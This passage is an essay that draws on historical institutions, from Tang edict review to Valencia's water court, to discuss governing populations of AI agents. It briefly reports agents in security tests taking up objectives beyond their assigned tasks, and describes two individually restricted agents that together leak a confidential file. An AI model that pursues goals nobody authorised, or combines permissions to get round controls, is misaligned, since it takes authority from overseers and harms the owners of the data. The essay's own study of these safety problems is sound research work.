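# Historical Institutions for Collective Decision as a Guide to Governing Populations of AI Agents

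## What problem do human societies and groups of AI agents share?

An institution is a set of rules, roles and means of enforcement that shapes how the actions of many individuals become a collective outcome. Parliaments, courts and guilds are institutions, and so is a village custom about how many cattle each household may graze. In *Institutions* (1991), the economic historian Douglass North described them as constraints people devise to structure their dealings with one another. He included informal constraints (customs, taboos, codes of conduct) as well as constitutions, laws and property rights.

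Groups of AI agents now need something similar. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and act over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans, acts through a tool such as a web browser or code editor, observes the result, and plans again. A multi-agent system is several such agents whose actions affect one another. The agents may have different owners or goals, and they need not exchange messages, since two agents that edit the same file form a system. One specification can also run as hundreds of separate agents, each with its own information.

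Researchers have begun to build such systems on a large scale. *Agensh* (2026) presents a single organisation of up to 1,024 agents working for one user. Ordinary companies are far from doing this. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connect their agents. More often, agents working for different employees end up interacting in a shared document, calendar or codebase, and nobody has planned how they should do so.

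### Agreement on the goal is not enough

In 1934 and 1935 Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, studied how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department managed jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the objectives, and neither appeared to be trying to expand his own power, yet they kept arguing over how to divide money between maintaining the grounds and supervising the children. They couldn't settle this the way textbook economics recommends, by comparing what an extra dollar achieves in each use, because nobody had a measure of what either kind of spending produced and the two men had different ideas of what a playground was. The works administrator saw it as a green space in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children played with adult guidance.

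Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, explained bounded rationality, which is decision-making with limited information, attention and reasoning. The classical model of choice requires a person to know every option, work out the consequences of each, and rank them all on one consistent scale. Simon's decision-makers instead search for options and stop at the first that is good enough, which he called satisficing. They also replace abstract goals with measurable subgoals, and divide the work among specialists connected by lines of communication and authority. Simon therefore saw large organisations as "machinery for coping with the limits of man's abilities to comprehend and compute".

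The drawback of this machinery is that specialists come to treat their own subgoal as the overall goal. Simon later examined how executives had read the same business case. Sales and accounting executives mostly saw a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organisation.

AI agents fit this description, at least roughly. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) points out that each agent has a limited context (the text a model can consider at once), a partial view of the situation and finite reasoning. Better models loosen these limits but don't remove them. However capable an agent is, it doesn't know what another agent changed a minute ago unless it has some way of finding out.

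### Free-riding

Members of a group may also have interests of their own. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act together to further a common interest unless someone coerces them or offers each of them a separate reward. This is a collective action problem, in which each member does better by not contributing, but all do worse if nobody contributes. Many social scientists had taken it for granted that a common interest was enough to make people act together.

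Suppose ten members have 10 units each and can either put all 10 into a common pot or keep them. The pot triples, and all ten members split it equally, including anyone who put in nothing. If everyone contributes, the pot grows from 100 to 300 and each member ends with 30. If nobody contributes, each ends with 10. If nine contribute and one holds back, the pot grows from 90 to 270, so the nine contributors end with 27 each and the free-rider, who also kept the original 10, ends with 37.

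| How many of the other nine contribute | Outcome for a member who contributes | Outcome for a member who keeps the 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 18 | 25 |
| 9 | 30 | 37 |

The difference is 7 in every row because, whatever the others do, a member who contributes 10 units adds 30 to the final pot and gets back a tenth of that, 3 units, and so loses 7 units overall. Free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it, is therefore the best choice for each member individually. But if all ten members free-ride, they end with 10 units each, when they could have had 30 each by all contributing.

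The incentive to contribute shrinks as the group grows. With two members, 15 of the 30 units would come back to the contributor, who would be better off for contributing. With a thousand members, only 0.03 units would come back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes the reasoning of someone in a very large group: if the supply of the shared good is inadequate, one more contribution won't make it adequate, and if it is adequate, one can have it without contributing.

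The same problem arises if the members are ten AI agents, each working for a different user on the same computing cluster and each given 10 hours of processor time. In this example, every hour an agent spends storing reusable results in a shared library saves three hours of work, spread evenly over the ten. An agent instructed to finish its own user's job will skip the library work and use what the others have stored. If the other nine spend all their time on the library, it ends with the equivalent of 37 hours and they end with 27 each. These numbers are invented, but *Worse Together* (2026) notes that different users and their agents already share computing clusters, as well as merge queues, in which changes wait to enter a common codebase.

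The agents don't have to be greedy for this conflict to arise, because it comes from their principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf they act. Olson claimed that even a wholly unselfish member of a large group would not rationally contribute, because the contribution would have no perceptible effect. He compared such a person to a man fighting a flood with a pail. This part of his argument is weaker than the rest because it depends on the premise that benefits too small to notice count for nothing. A member who cared equally about everyone would contribute in a group of any size, because doing so would turn 10 units into 30. An AI agent that gives weight to the interests of everyone on the cluster therefore has a reason to help with the library that an agent serving only one user lacks.

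The same conflict arises when people or agents take from a commons. A commons is a shared resource, such as a fishery or a pasture, that is hard to keep others out of and that each user leaves with less for the rest. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) gave four AI agents a shared energy reserve that refills under moderate use and degrades under heavy use, and its argument extends to shared computing capacity. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues use the term "artificial commons" for the computing power, open-source code and public databases that agents share. Their position paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, lists the failures they expect to reappear there, including free-riding, over-extraction, cascades of punishment and failures to repair cooperation once it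 has broken down.

The paper proposes evaluating the "model-in-institution", meaning the agents together with the rules they live under. It pays special attention to sanctions, the penalties imposed on members for breaking a rule, but doesn't conclude that agents need more punishment. A sanction also needs a setting that makes it intelligible, legitimate, proportionate and reversible. The paper presents all this as an agenda for experiments.

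### Different problems need different remedies

In the example of the pot, a fine of 8 units for not contributing can solve the problem. It reduces the lone free-rider's payoff from 37 to 29, below the 30 that contributing would have brought. Olson called such rewards and penalties selective incentives, because they fall on individuals according to whether they contribute. He argued that compulsory membership was by far the most important factor in keeping large national labour unions alive. North observed that people usually find cooperation worthwhile when they deal with each other repeatedly, know how the others behaved before, and are few in number. When many strangers meet only once, somebody has to enforce agreements, and enforcement itself takes resources.

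In a coordination problem, members of a group gain by acting compatibly and must settle on one of several workable conventions. Fines don't help a group that only lacks a convention. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes thirty agents that came online together to build a game. Eighteen of them gave their branch (a separate line of work within a shared code repository) the same name, though no agent stood to gain from the clash. A rule that each agent put its own number in the name would have solved the problem, and once such a rule is known, every agent has its own reason to follow it. The workers in *Agensh* use a similar convention. Each announces which piece of work it is taking, and workers whose claims overlap settle them by direct message.

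Real cases often combine a need for a shared convention with conflicting interests. Long-distance traders developed standard weights and measures to make dealing in foreign ports cheaper. But in the North African and Middle Eastern bazaars that North describes, measures remain only partly standardised, and traders make money by knowing more than the other side. Announcing a convention may not be enough where some people profit from confusion.

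A group can reach the wrong judgement even when all its members want the right answer and follow the same procedure. Anthropic tested this by dividing the facts of a decision among four agents. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while the facts that each agent alone knew favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running the strongest model chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time.

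A penalty for holding out against the majority would make this worse by silencing the agent with the decisive fact, and so would a convention of going along with the first answer. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) draws on research about how groups acquire knowledge, some of which found that more communication can speed up a premature consensus. It recommends collecting assessments before the assessors see each other's views, and choosing reviewers from different operators and, if possible, different families of models. The variety matters because a vote among copies of one model adds little evidence. The copies tend to make correlated errors, which are mistakes that several decision-makers make together because they share information, training or incentives.

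### Why well-behaved agents can form a badly behaved group

AI developers put much of their safety effort into alignment, which means training a model to act as its developers and users intend. In the computing cluster, every agent does what its user asked, yet none of them builds the shared library, so alignment alone may not be enough.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that safety is not compositional, meaning that two agents can each be safe on every input and still form an unsafe system once they can send each other messages. For example, an office might have one agent that reads confidential files but can't send anything outside, and another that sends email but can't open the files. Each is harmless alone, but a message from the first to the second is enough to leak a file. The theorem establishes that such pairs exist, but experiments are needed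 to find out how often they occur in practice.

The experimental evidence supports this, though it is incomplete. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) found that a single model's good behaviour did not automatically carry over to a team of its copies. One apparent cause was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a duty to the others. Appointing one agent as safety lead and giving the team a shared document of safety requirements restored behaviour to the level of the single agent. The study covered only Anthropic's Claude models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also notes that no study in this line of work has established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they met, so some of the problems may have existed before the agents formed a team. Still, the team recovered through an institutional remedy, a role and a set of rules, without any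 retraining of the model.

### Comparing institutions

Fei and colleagues compare arrangements as different as an empire and a team of agents by asking four questions: who proposes, who reviews, who executes, and how errors are corrected. In a software team, one agent might draft a plan, another approve it or send it back, and a third write the code, which goes back for repair if it fails tests. The review step is a gate. The governance topology is the pattern of who passes work to whom and who may approve, reject or vote on it. Fei and colleagues used the four questions to turn seven historical governments into working systems of agents.

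The questions follow the stages of a piece of work but leave out why anyone would contribute to it or obey. This omission hardly matters when one owner gives a team a single task, but is important on a shared cluster.

They also omit who sets the goals, because the tasks in that study came from standard tests with the goals already set. In politics, people fight mostly over who sets the goals. The question also arises for AI agents. Törnberg reports that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal security tests took up shared objectives beyond their assigned tasks. He argues that humans must keep authority over collective purposes and acceptable risks, and be accountable to the people affected for how they use it, while agents decide how to do the work. He draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who separated the rules for everyday conduct from the rules about who may make and change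 them. A group of agents could follow all the everyday rules and still serve a purpose that was not chosen by anyone with the right to choose it.

Fei and colleagues treat past institutions as templates that people have already tried, and deny that they are literal equivalents of AI systems. But an institution can last for centuries without working well. North thought economic history was overwhelmingly a story of societies that failed to find rules for sustained growth, and the bazaars he described have survived for thousands of years despite their costs.

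There is some evidence that human societies and groups of AI agents share problems. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorted failures from 1,642 records of AI systems at work almost perfectly into the problems that organisation scholars had identified among people. Broad categories make such a fit easier, and the paper leaves open which solutions will suit agents. Reid and colleagues expect some to transfer directly. A company can separate the agent that requests a payment from the agent that approves it, as it does with clerks, but it can't deter either agent by threatening dismissal.

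## How did past states divide proposing, reviewing, executing and correcting?

The seven governments that Fei and colleagues compared range from a Greek city to an empire that stretched from Korea to eastern Europe. In all of them, decision-makers relied on others, who were often far away and sometimes disloyal, to tell them what was happening and carry out their orders. The governments handled this by dividing proposing, reviewing, executing and correcting errors in different ways. All seven changed over time, so the accounts below mostly describe each in one period.

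### Inspectors in the provinces: Qin and Han China

The king of Qin conquered the last of his rivals in 221 BCE and became the first emperor of China. Earlier kings had granted distant territory to relatives and allies, whose descendants came to rule it as their own. The First Emperor instead divided the country into commanderies and the commanderies into counties, and sent salaried officials to run them. He could transfer or dismiss them, and their sons had no claim to the post. The Han dynasty (202 BCE to 220 CE) at first gave the eastern half of the country to kings, but relied mainly on commanderies after seven kings rebelled in 154 BCE. The historian Zhang Guogang (2026), in *從三公九卿到三省六部*, considers this kind of rule far more efficient than feudal monarchy in the West.

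In Han China, ministers at court proposed policies, the emperor decided, and governors and county magistrates carried out his decisions. Most review came afterwards. Governors sent yearly accounts to the capital, and a separate staff of inspectors, called censors, watched officials for misconduct. But a governor several weeks' journey away could send false accounts, so in 106 BCE Emperor Wu divided most of the country into thirteen regions and gave each an inspector. The inspector ranked far below the governors he inspected, so he had little power of his own and a good chance of promotion if he exposed one of them. His instructions limited him to six matters, including unjust verdicts and collusion with powerful local families.

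The *Book of Han*, the dynasty's official history, describes an inspector named Zhu Bo keeping to those limits. Several hundred petitioners blocked his carriage while he was touring his region. Zhu sent those with complaints about junior county officials to the commandery, because such officials were too minor for him to investigate. Anyone accusing a governor or a magistrate could come to his headquarters after the tour. The petitioners dispersed, and Zhu later found that an old clerk had organised them to test him.

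The inspectors eventually became the kind of regional power they were meant to prevent. The court raised their rank over time, and in 188 CE, while struggling with rebellions, it turned several inspectorates into governorships with their own armies. As the dynasty collapsed, regional warlords divided the country among themselves.

### Sending a draft back: Tang China

Inspectors could report a corrupt governor but couldn't stop the court from issuing a bad order. The Tang dynasty (618–907) tried to do so by dividing the central government into three departments. The Secretariat drafted edicts, the Chancellery reviewed them, and the Department of State Affairs carried them out through six ministries (Personnel, Revenue, Rites, War, Justice and Works). The Tang inherited this system from the Sui dynasty. *Three Departments and Six Ministries System*, a popular account, says the Sui Chancellery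 was already responsible for returning the emperor's improper edicts and correcting errors in memorials, the written submissions officials sent him.

In 657 a scholar-official named Su Jing proposed that Emperor Gaozong replace the standard handbook of medicines, which was about 150 years old. As *Medicines in Circulation* recounts, the court sent an order throughout the empire to seek out medicines for the new edition, which appeared in 659. Tang regulations laid down this route for a major edict:

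1. A drafter in the Secretariat wrote the text on the emperor's instructions. He signed it along with the department's head and deputy head.
2. Supervising secretaries in the Chancellery read it for faults of policy, law and wording. They could mark it and send it back.
3. If they accepted it, the Chancellery's officers signed and asked the emperor for permission to put it into effect. He wrote "approved" on the document.
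4. The Chancellery filed that copy and sent a transcript to the Department of State Affairs, which passed it to the ministry concerned.
5. The ministry turned it into instructions for local officials, who in this case had to supply medicines.

The emperor therefore gave his view before an edict was drafted and again after the Chancellery reviewed it. The Chancellery could make him reconsider by objecting, but he could still insist on the edict.

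An official's refusal to co-sign an edict sometimes stopped it. In 626 Emperor Taizong accepted a chief minister's proposal to conscript boys aged 16 to 18. *The Upright Minister*, another popular account, tells how the official Wei Zheng refused to co-sign the edict. He argued that the emperor had already broken a promise of tax exemptions and was now breaking the conscription rules, so people would stop trusting his word. Taizong gave way. The story may be embellished, since later generations treated Taizong as a model emperor. McMullen notes in *The Big Cats Will Play* that tradition has accepted Taizong's court discussions as the medieval state at its most compassionate. Even if the story is entirely accurate, Wei succeeded because Taizong was willing to listen.

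Practice departed from the formal scheme almost from the start. *唐代三省制之發展研究*, a study of how the three departments developed, divides their history into six periods. In the first, leading officials of the Department of State Affairs served as the principal chief ministers, so the department meant to carry out policy also had a large part in making it. Chief ministers from the different departments also met as a council. Meng Xianshi's *略论唐代宰相制度* (2025) traces how this council of part-time members became a full-time body, and how a single chief minister came to lead it in the later Tang. Once the people responsible for drafting and reviewing had agreed on a policy in council, the Chancellery was less likely to object to the text.

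Emperors also found ways around the written procedure. Ono, in *唐代後半における宣と制勅の関係*, finds that in the second half of the dynasty emperors' spoken messages entered at every stage, from drafting to execution. Ono thinks these messages kept business moving smoothly, which is plausible, but reviewers couldn't send back a spoken message. Emperors controlled information too. Ye Wei (2018), in *信息与权力*, shows that in the later Tang an official's direct memorial went to the emperor first, and neither the chief ministers nor the Hanlin academicians, the scholars who advised him privately, could read it unless he let them. When he withheld reports from the provinces, they were in a poor position to judge edicts about those provinces.

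Zhang describes the three departments as an attempt to put technical constraints on decisions at the centre, and dates their decay to the end of the Kaiyuan period (713–741), less than halfway through the dynasty. The separation between the people who wrote orders and the people who checked them weakened. Meng points out that the chief ministers' powers grew over the same years, so emperors were not simply taking power from their ministers.

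Individual reviewers could still be stubborn. In the early ninth century, a supervising secretary named Li Fan wrote his objections directly on the yellow paper of the edicts. When a clerk suggested attaching a separate white sheet, Li replied that this would be a memorandum, not a rejection.

The Tang also kept a Censorate, which investigated officials and could impeach them. Its members sat with officials from the Secretariat and the Chancellery on joint tribunals that heard petitions and important criminal cases. These tribunals had the same weakness as the review of edicts. *唐代三司制度研究* (2004), which reconstructs them from individual cases, finds that they lacked a stable legal basis. In the later period the emperor appointed their members case by case, and when court factions were fighting, politics often decided the verdict.

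### Lot, rotation, audit and challenge: Athens

Athenians worried most about one man, or a few, taking over the city. Tyrants had ruled it for much of the sixth century BCE, and aristocratic families then fought for control until an uprising in 508. The democracy that followed lasted until 322, with two interruptions. Josiah Ober's *Learning from Athens* puts the population at about a quarter of a million, of whom around 30,000 were adult male citizens. Women, slaves and resident foreigners had no vote.

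In ancient Athens, proposals went first to a Council of 500. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, traditionally attributed to Aristotle, explains that the Assembly couldn't vote on anything unless the Council had considered it and put it on the agenda. Any citizen could attend the Assembly, speak and vote by show of hands. *Democratic Collapse and Recovery in Ancient Athens (413-403 BCE)* (Carugati and Ober, 2023) estimates that 6,000 to 8,000 usually attended. Boards of officials carried out the decisions. Juries, usually of 201 to 501 citizens, heard lawsuits and complaints against officials, and voted by secret ballot without discussing the case.

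A lottery filled most of these positions. Lyttkens, Tridimas and Lindgren (2018), in *Making direct democracy work*, count 500 councillors, 6,000 potential jurors and 600 officials chosen this way each year. The Athenians elected generals and a few financial officers because those jobs needed particular skill, but they thought elections generally favoured the elite. There is some evidence that the two methods produced different results. Taylor (2007), in *From the Whole Citizen Body*, found that the lottery spread offices widely across Attica, the territory of Athens, while elections favoured districts near the city.

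Rotation kept men chosen by lot from staying in office. A man could hold a given office only once in his life, though he could sit on the Council twice, in non-consecutive years. The limit was strictest for the Council's president, who kept the state seal and the keys to the temples where Athens stored its treasure and records. He served for one night and one day and could never serve again. The weblog Equality by Lot (2012) quotes the legal scholars Adriaan Lanni and Adrian Vermeule, who think the lot, rotation and the sharing of each office among several men worked together to stop anyone from gaining too much influence.

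The lottery also mixed people who would otherwise not have met. Each of the ten tribes sent 50 councillors, from villages and neighbourhoods on the coast, in the farming interior and in the city. The village of Prasiai, with about 180 adult male citizens, sent three. Ober argues that a year of working together taught councillors who knew what and whom they could trust, so the Council could draw on knowledge from all over Attica. He illustrates this with an imaginary councillor, because no personal account of serving on the Council survives. His argument rests on the Council's design and on Athens's success over its rivals, which could have had other causes.

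An official picked at random might be incompetent or a thief, so the Athenians examined every official when he left office. Faraguna's *Magistrates' Accountability and Epigraphic Documents* describes a financial audit followed by a review of the official's general conduct. An official who had embezzled or taken bribes repaid ten times the sum. For the review of conduct, examiners sat in public during market hours. Within three days after an official passed the financial audit, anyone could hand them a whitened tablet with the official's name, the alleged offence and a suggested penalty. If the examiner thought the charge had merit, it could reach a jury.

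The audit did not cover the most influential people in the city. Because officials were chosen by lot, a man with political ambitions made his name by speaking in the Assembly, and speakers did not have to submit accounts. By about 415 BCE the Athenians had a remedy, the *graphe paranomon*, or challenge to an unlawful decree. Any citizen could prosecute the man who had proposed a decree, and a jury of at least 501 would decide whether the decree was unlawful or, as Athenians came to interpret the charge, merely harmful. The jury could annul the decree at any time, but it could punish the proposer only if the case came within a year. The punishment was sometimes a fine large enough to leave him in debt for life. The Athenians reasoned that the people were never wrong, so if they had made a bad decision, somebody must have misled them.

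Accusers also faced a penalty if they won less than a fifth of the votes (fewer than 101 on a jury of 501). They paid a fine of 1,000 drachmas, more than a year's wages for most workers, and lost the right to bring such cases.

One of the best-known challenges came soon after a civil war. In 403 BCE Thrasybulus, who had led the democrats back to power, proposed giving citizenship to everyone who had joined their return, including some slaves. Archinus, another democrat, prosecuted him for making an illegal proposal, and the measure failed. Aristotle praises Archinus as a statesman. The men who had been promised citizenship for fighting for the democracy presumably disagreed, but they had no vote in the Assembly or on the jury.

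Athens also used these arrangements to run a complicated operation. In 325 BCE the Assembly decided to set up a naval station in the Adriatic to protect the city's grain supply from pirates. Ober describes a surviving decree that divided the work of sending out the ships among about 14 bodies, most of them made up of amateurs. The first three captains to bring their ships to the dock would receive golden crowns. Anyone who neglected his part would be fined 10,000 drachmas, and officials who failed to punish the guilty would also be fined. The Council had to meet on the dock until the ships left. It could add details to the Assembly's orders but couldn't cancel them.

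The worst failures came from the Assembly. In 427 BCE it ordered the killing of all the men of Mytilene, a rebellious ally, but changed its mind the next day. The ship carrying the new decision arrived just in time to stop the massacre. In 406 the Assembly condemned eight generals together, without proper trials, for failing to rescue survivors after the naval battle of Arginusae. Someone tried to challenge this as illegal but withdrew when others threatened to prosecute him. The Assembly had gone further in 411, after a catastrophic defeat in Sicily and a campaign of assassinations by supporters of oligarchy. On the advice of a special board, it suspended the right to challenge unlawful decrees and handed power to a group of four hundred.

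Besides the defeat, Carugati and Ober blame the Assembly's inability to bind itself, since a simple majority could ignore whatever an earlier majority had promised. Wealthy citizens, for example, couldn't be sure how much of their property the Assembly would take to pay for the war. When the democracy returned in 403 after a second oligarchy, it separated permanent laws from decrees about particular matters. Only special boards of lawmakers could now pass a law, only the Assembly could convene those boards, and no decree could contradict a law. Canevaro, in *Athenian Constitutionalism*, observes that Athenians then debated new laws as if they had a constitution, although no separate document of that kind existed.

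The reformed democracy survived for about 80 years, through further military defeats, until Macedon overthrew it. Its survival supports the argument that the earlier system had a design flaw, though two brutal oligarchies had also made Athenians less willing to try another.

The courts also had problems. Faraguna recounts a story, told in a courtroom speech, that Athens executed nine of its ten treasurers for embezzlement before discovering what had happened to the missing money and sparing the tenth. The speaker is the only source and probably exaggerated. *Judicial Review by the People Themselves* (Carugati, Calvert and Weingast, 2023) identifies unpredictability and partisanship as the dangers of letting popular juries review decisions. Partisanship is easy to find. Of the 35 challenges known from 403 to 322 BC, 18 concerned decrees granting honours or citizenship, and Lyttkens and colleagues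 suggest that politicians used these cases partly to measure their own and their rivals' support. The surviving cases may not be typical, because most come from literary texts, and the copyists of those texts liked personal conflicts.

### Ruling at a distance: the Mongol Empire and Edo Japan

The Mongols conquered much of Asia and eastern Europe in the thirteenth century, and had to command armies months of travel apart. The great khan proposed campaigns and discussed them with princes and generals at an assembly called a *kurultai*, which also chose his successor. There was little other review. Commanders of units of ten, a hundred, a thousand and ten thousand men carried out his orders, and overseers in conquered cities supervised taxes and local rulers. Riders carried messages between them, changing horses at a chain of relay stations.

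People abused the relay stations. Anyone with an official tablet could demand horses and food from the local population, and during the 1240s princes handed out tablets freely, including to merchants. When Möngke became great khan in 1251, he recalled the old tablets, barred merchants from using the horses, and forbade princes to issue orders about the provinces without consulting his officials. These measures worked, but they depended on a strong khan, and the Mongols had no fixed rule for choosing one. After Möngke died in 1259, two of his brothers, Kublai and Ariq Böke, each held an assembly that declared him great khan. They fought for four years, and the empire broke into separate states.

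The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from Edo (now Tokyo) between 1603 and 1868, worried about the regional lords, who had fought one another for over a century. They let some 260 lords govern their own domains, with their own taxes, laws and soldiers. The shogun's senior councillors proposed national policy, and the lords carried it out at home. But a lord needed the shogun's permission to marry or repair a castle. From the 1630s lords also had to spend about half their time in Edo, and their wives and heirs stayed there permanently as hostages. Inspectors called *metsuke* watched the shogun's retainers, and more senior inspectors watched the lords.

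In 1619 the shogunate took the rich domain of Hiroshima from the general Fukushima Masanori because he had repaired his castle without proper permission. Punishments like this helped keep the peace for more than two centuries, but they also left the country badly organised for a threat from outside. When American warships arrived in 1853 to demand that Japan open its ports, the shogunate broke with tradition and asked the lords for advice, but they did not agree on an answer. The request made the shogunate look weak. Domains in the south-west bought modern weapons, formed an alliance and brought down the shogunate in 1868.

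### Getting several bodies to agree: the Haudenosaunee and the United States

The Haudenosaunee, whom Europeans called the Iroquois, were five nations in what is now New York State: the Mohawk, Oneida, Onondaga, Cayuga and Seneca. According to their tradition, they formed a confederacy to end a cycle of revenge killings among themselves. A sixth nation, the Tuscarora, joined in the early eighteenth century. Fifty chiefs sat on the confederacy's Grand Council. Clan mothers, the senior women of the clans, chose the chiefs and could remove one who ignored repeated warnings.

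The council reached agreement in stages. The Mohawk and Seneca chiefs discussed a matter first and settled on a common view. They then passed the matter across the council fire to the Oneida and Cayuga chiefs, who did the same. If the two sides agreed, the Onondaga, who kept the fire, confirmed the decision. If not, the Onondaga sent the matter back for more discussion. Each nation then carried out the decision itself.

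In 1701 the confederacy made peace with the French and their allies at Montreal and renewed its ties with the English at Albany, which kept it out of much of the fighting between the two empires. But the council had no way to decide when its members could not agree. During the American Revolution the nations couldn't settle on a common position, and in 1777 they put out the council fire. Most of the Oneida and Tuscarora fought beside the Americans, and most of the others beside the British.

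The new United States had trouble getting its states to act together. Its first constitution gave Congress no power to tax, and any amendment needed the consent of all thirteen states. The constitution of 1787 created a stronger central government, but divided its powers because the framers also feared that a faction might capture it. Members of Congress propose laws, and both the House of Representatives and the Senate must pass them. The president can veto a bill, and Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Federal departments carry out the laws, while the states keep their own governments and powers. Courts can strike down unlawful acts, and voters can replace politicians.

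In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do this without Congress. Truman strongly disagreed with the ruling, but he returned the mills the same day.

Requiring so much agreement also lets a minority prevent action. In 1922 the House passed a bill to make lynching a federal crime. Southern senators blocked it and later bills by prolonging debate to prevent a vote, a Senate practice that the constitution doesn't mention. Congress didn't pass such a law until 2022.

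Historians disagree about how much the United States owed to the Haudenosaunee. Benjamin Franklin knew of their confederacy, and remarked in 1751 that it would be strange if six nations of "ignorant savages" could form a lasting union and a dozen English colonies could not. Carugati and Schneider (2023), in *Governance Archaeology*, read this as an attempt to shame the colonists into organising. They also cite the Haudenosaunee artist Amelia Winger-Bearskin, who holds that the colonists copied the idea of a confederation but removed women's power. In 1988 Congress passed a resolution acknowledging Haudenosaunee influence on the Constitution.

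The anthropologist Elisabeth Tooker argued in the same year that the evidence for such influence was very thin. She pointed out that the confederacy's clan mothers, inherited titles and unanimous decisions have no counterpart in the constitution. Her objection is strong against the claim that the framers copied Haudenosaunee institutions, but weaker against the claim that the confederacy was a nearby example showing that separate peoples could unite and still govern themselves. Franklin's remark depends only on the second claim.

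### A party beside the state: the Soviet Union

The Bolsheviks took power in Russia in 1917 and soon faced a civil war. They needed experienced officers and administrators, but many of these had served the tsar and could not be relied on. The Red Army employed tens of thousands of former tsarist officers and placed a political commissar beside each commander, with the right to countersign his orders. The Communist Party later extended a similar system to the whole country. Party committees shadowed ministries, factories and regional governments, and the party kept lists of important posts that nobody could fill without its approval.

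In the Soviet Union, the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, proposed and decided policy. The parliament reviewed it in form only and voted for it unanimously. Ministries and planning agencies turned it into targets for factories and farms. The party's control commissions and the secret police looked for misconduct. Under Stalin, the secret police also killed and imprisoned huge numbers of innocent people.

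This structure could concentrate the country's efforts on a single goal. After Germany invaded in 1941, a central evacuation council moved more than 1,500 industrial plants east in about five months, and many were soon producing weapons again.

The Soviet system was much worse at finding out the truth. In 1959 Alexei Larionov, the party chief of Ryazan province, promised to triple the province's meat deliveries to the state in one year. Local officials met the target by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock and by buying animals from other provinces. Moscow gave Larionov one of its highest honours. The next year deliveries collapsed, and he killed himself. Many people in Ryazan must have known what was happening, but the officials who could have exposed it answered to the same party that was celebrating the result.

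### What the governments shared and what they gave up

Each of these governments gave some people the job of checking what others had done. The check tended to work when the checker's position did not depend on the person being checked. Han inspectors answered to the emperor, not to the governors. Athens chose its jurors by lottery, and American judges keep their jobs when they rule against a president. The Tang Chancellery and the Soviet control commissions could check lower officials but were weak against the ruler or party that appointed them.

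Governments also set aside formal procedures under pressure. The Han court gave its regional governors armies during a rebellion, and Athens suspended its main legal safeguard during a war. Tang emperors used spoken messages even in quiet times because they were convenient. All eight governments also relied on what people wanted or feared, such as promotion, honour, the loss of property and the safety of their families.

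| Government | What its arrangements did well | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and Han China | Uniform rule over long distances | Any firm check on the emperor's own orders |
| Tang China | A second reading before an order went out | Speed, which emperors recovered by going around the review |
| Athens | Wide participation and little chance for one man to dominate | Expertise, consistency and fairness to the accused |
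| Mongol Empire | Fast command across a continent | An orderly succession |
| Edo Japan | More than two centuries of internal peace | The ability to act together against an outside threat |
| Haudenosaunee Confederacy | Peace among nations that kept their independence | A way to decide when they disagreed |
| United States | Protection against one branch taking over | Speed, and the power to overcome a determined minority |
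| Soviet Union | Concentrating resources on one goal | Honest reports and independent criticism |

Seven of the eight could also use force against members who refused to comply. The exception was the Haudenosaunee council, which had no army or police of its own to send against a nation and relied on kinship, ceremony and persuasion.

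## How were rules enforced where there was no strong ruler?

Like the Haudenosaunee council, farmers who shared a canal and merchants who sent goods overseas often had to manage without force, because the nearest government was too far away or too slow to police them. In *Beyond Markets and States*, Elinor Ostrom recounts that many twentieth-century scholars doubted such people could sustain shared goods without a government.

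In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) looked for communities that had enforced rules without a strong ruler. She compared mountain pastures in Switzerland, forests in Japan, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The users ran all of these themselves, and some had done so for more than five hundred years.

### The farmers' court at Valencia

Eight main canals carry water from the Turia River to 16,000 hectares of farmland around Valencia, Spain. Most farms are smaller than a hectare. Rain is scarce, so a farmer who takes water out of turn can ruin a neighbour's crop. On 29 May 1435, 84 farmers from two of the canals met in a monastery to write down who had a right to water, how they would share it in good and bad years, and what fines they would charge. Many of the rules were already old, and some dated from before 1238, when Valencia was still under Muslim rule.

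The farmers on each of seven canals elect a chief officer, the syndic, who must farm land on that canal. When water is moderately short, as it usually is, it passes from farm to farm in a fixed order. Each farmer opens a gate when the water arrives and takes as much as the crops need, without wasting any. A farmer who isn't ready has to wait for the next round.

Ostrom identified eight features that long-lived systems like this one had in common, and called them design principles.

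1. The boundaries are clear. In Valencia, land that farmers were already irrigating before 1238 has a right to water, and other land mostly does not. Farmers who repair the canal therefore know that outsiders won't take the benefit.
2. The rules fit local conditions, and people who benefit more pay more. In nearby Murcia, where water is scarcer, each farmer gets a fixed length of time instead of an unlimited turn. In both places the farmers who receive the most water pay the highest fees.
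3. Most users can help change the rules. People who use a canal every week are the first to notice when a rule has stopped working.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to them. Valencia's syndics employ guards called ditch-riders to patrol the canals, and the farmers watch the guards as well as each other.
5. Penalties start small and rise if the offence is serious or the offender repeats it. Ostrom called these graduated sanctions.
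6. Disputes get a quick and cheap hearing. The seven syndics sit as a court every Thursday morning outside Valencia's cathedral. Nobody brings a lawyer, the syndic of the canal in question takes no part in the decision, and the others give their verdict at once.
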